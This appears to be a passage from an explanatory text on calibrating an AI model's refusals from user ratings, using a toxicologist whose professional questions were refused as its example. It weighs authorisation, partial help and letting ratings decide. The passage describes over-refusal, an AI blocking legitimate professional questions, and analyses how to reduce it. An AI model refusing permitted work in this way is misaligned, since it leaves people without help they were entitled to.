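If the score marks all 20 professional questions as harmful, fitting to the toxicologist's complaints gives ε ≈ −3.54. The margin on these questions falls to −1.54, and the estimated chance that the user prefers refusal falls from 88% to 18%. The adjustment doesn't affect harmful requests outside the authorised topics. Without a separate ε, the 20 complaints would lower δ instead, and any harmful request wrongly scored as benign would lose more of its margin.

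Authorisation requires someone to verify users and decide which topics each profession needs, and people can share accounts or lie. It also doesn't help people who have a good reason but no credentials, such as a novelist or someone who fears that a relative has poisoned them. Partial help can meet some of these needs, since the person who fears poisoning mainly needs to know the symptoms and whom to call. A small number of people will still not get an answer they could have used safely. Letting ratings alone decide would give them that answer, but it would also remove the refusal for anyone who complained about it often enough.
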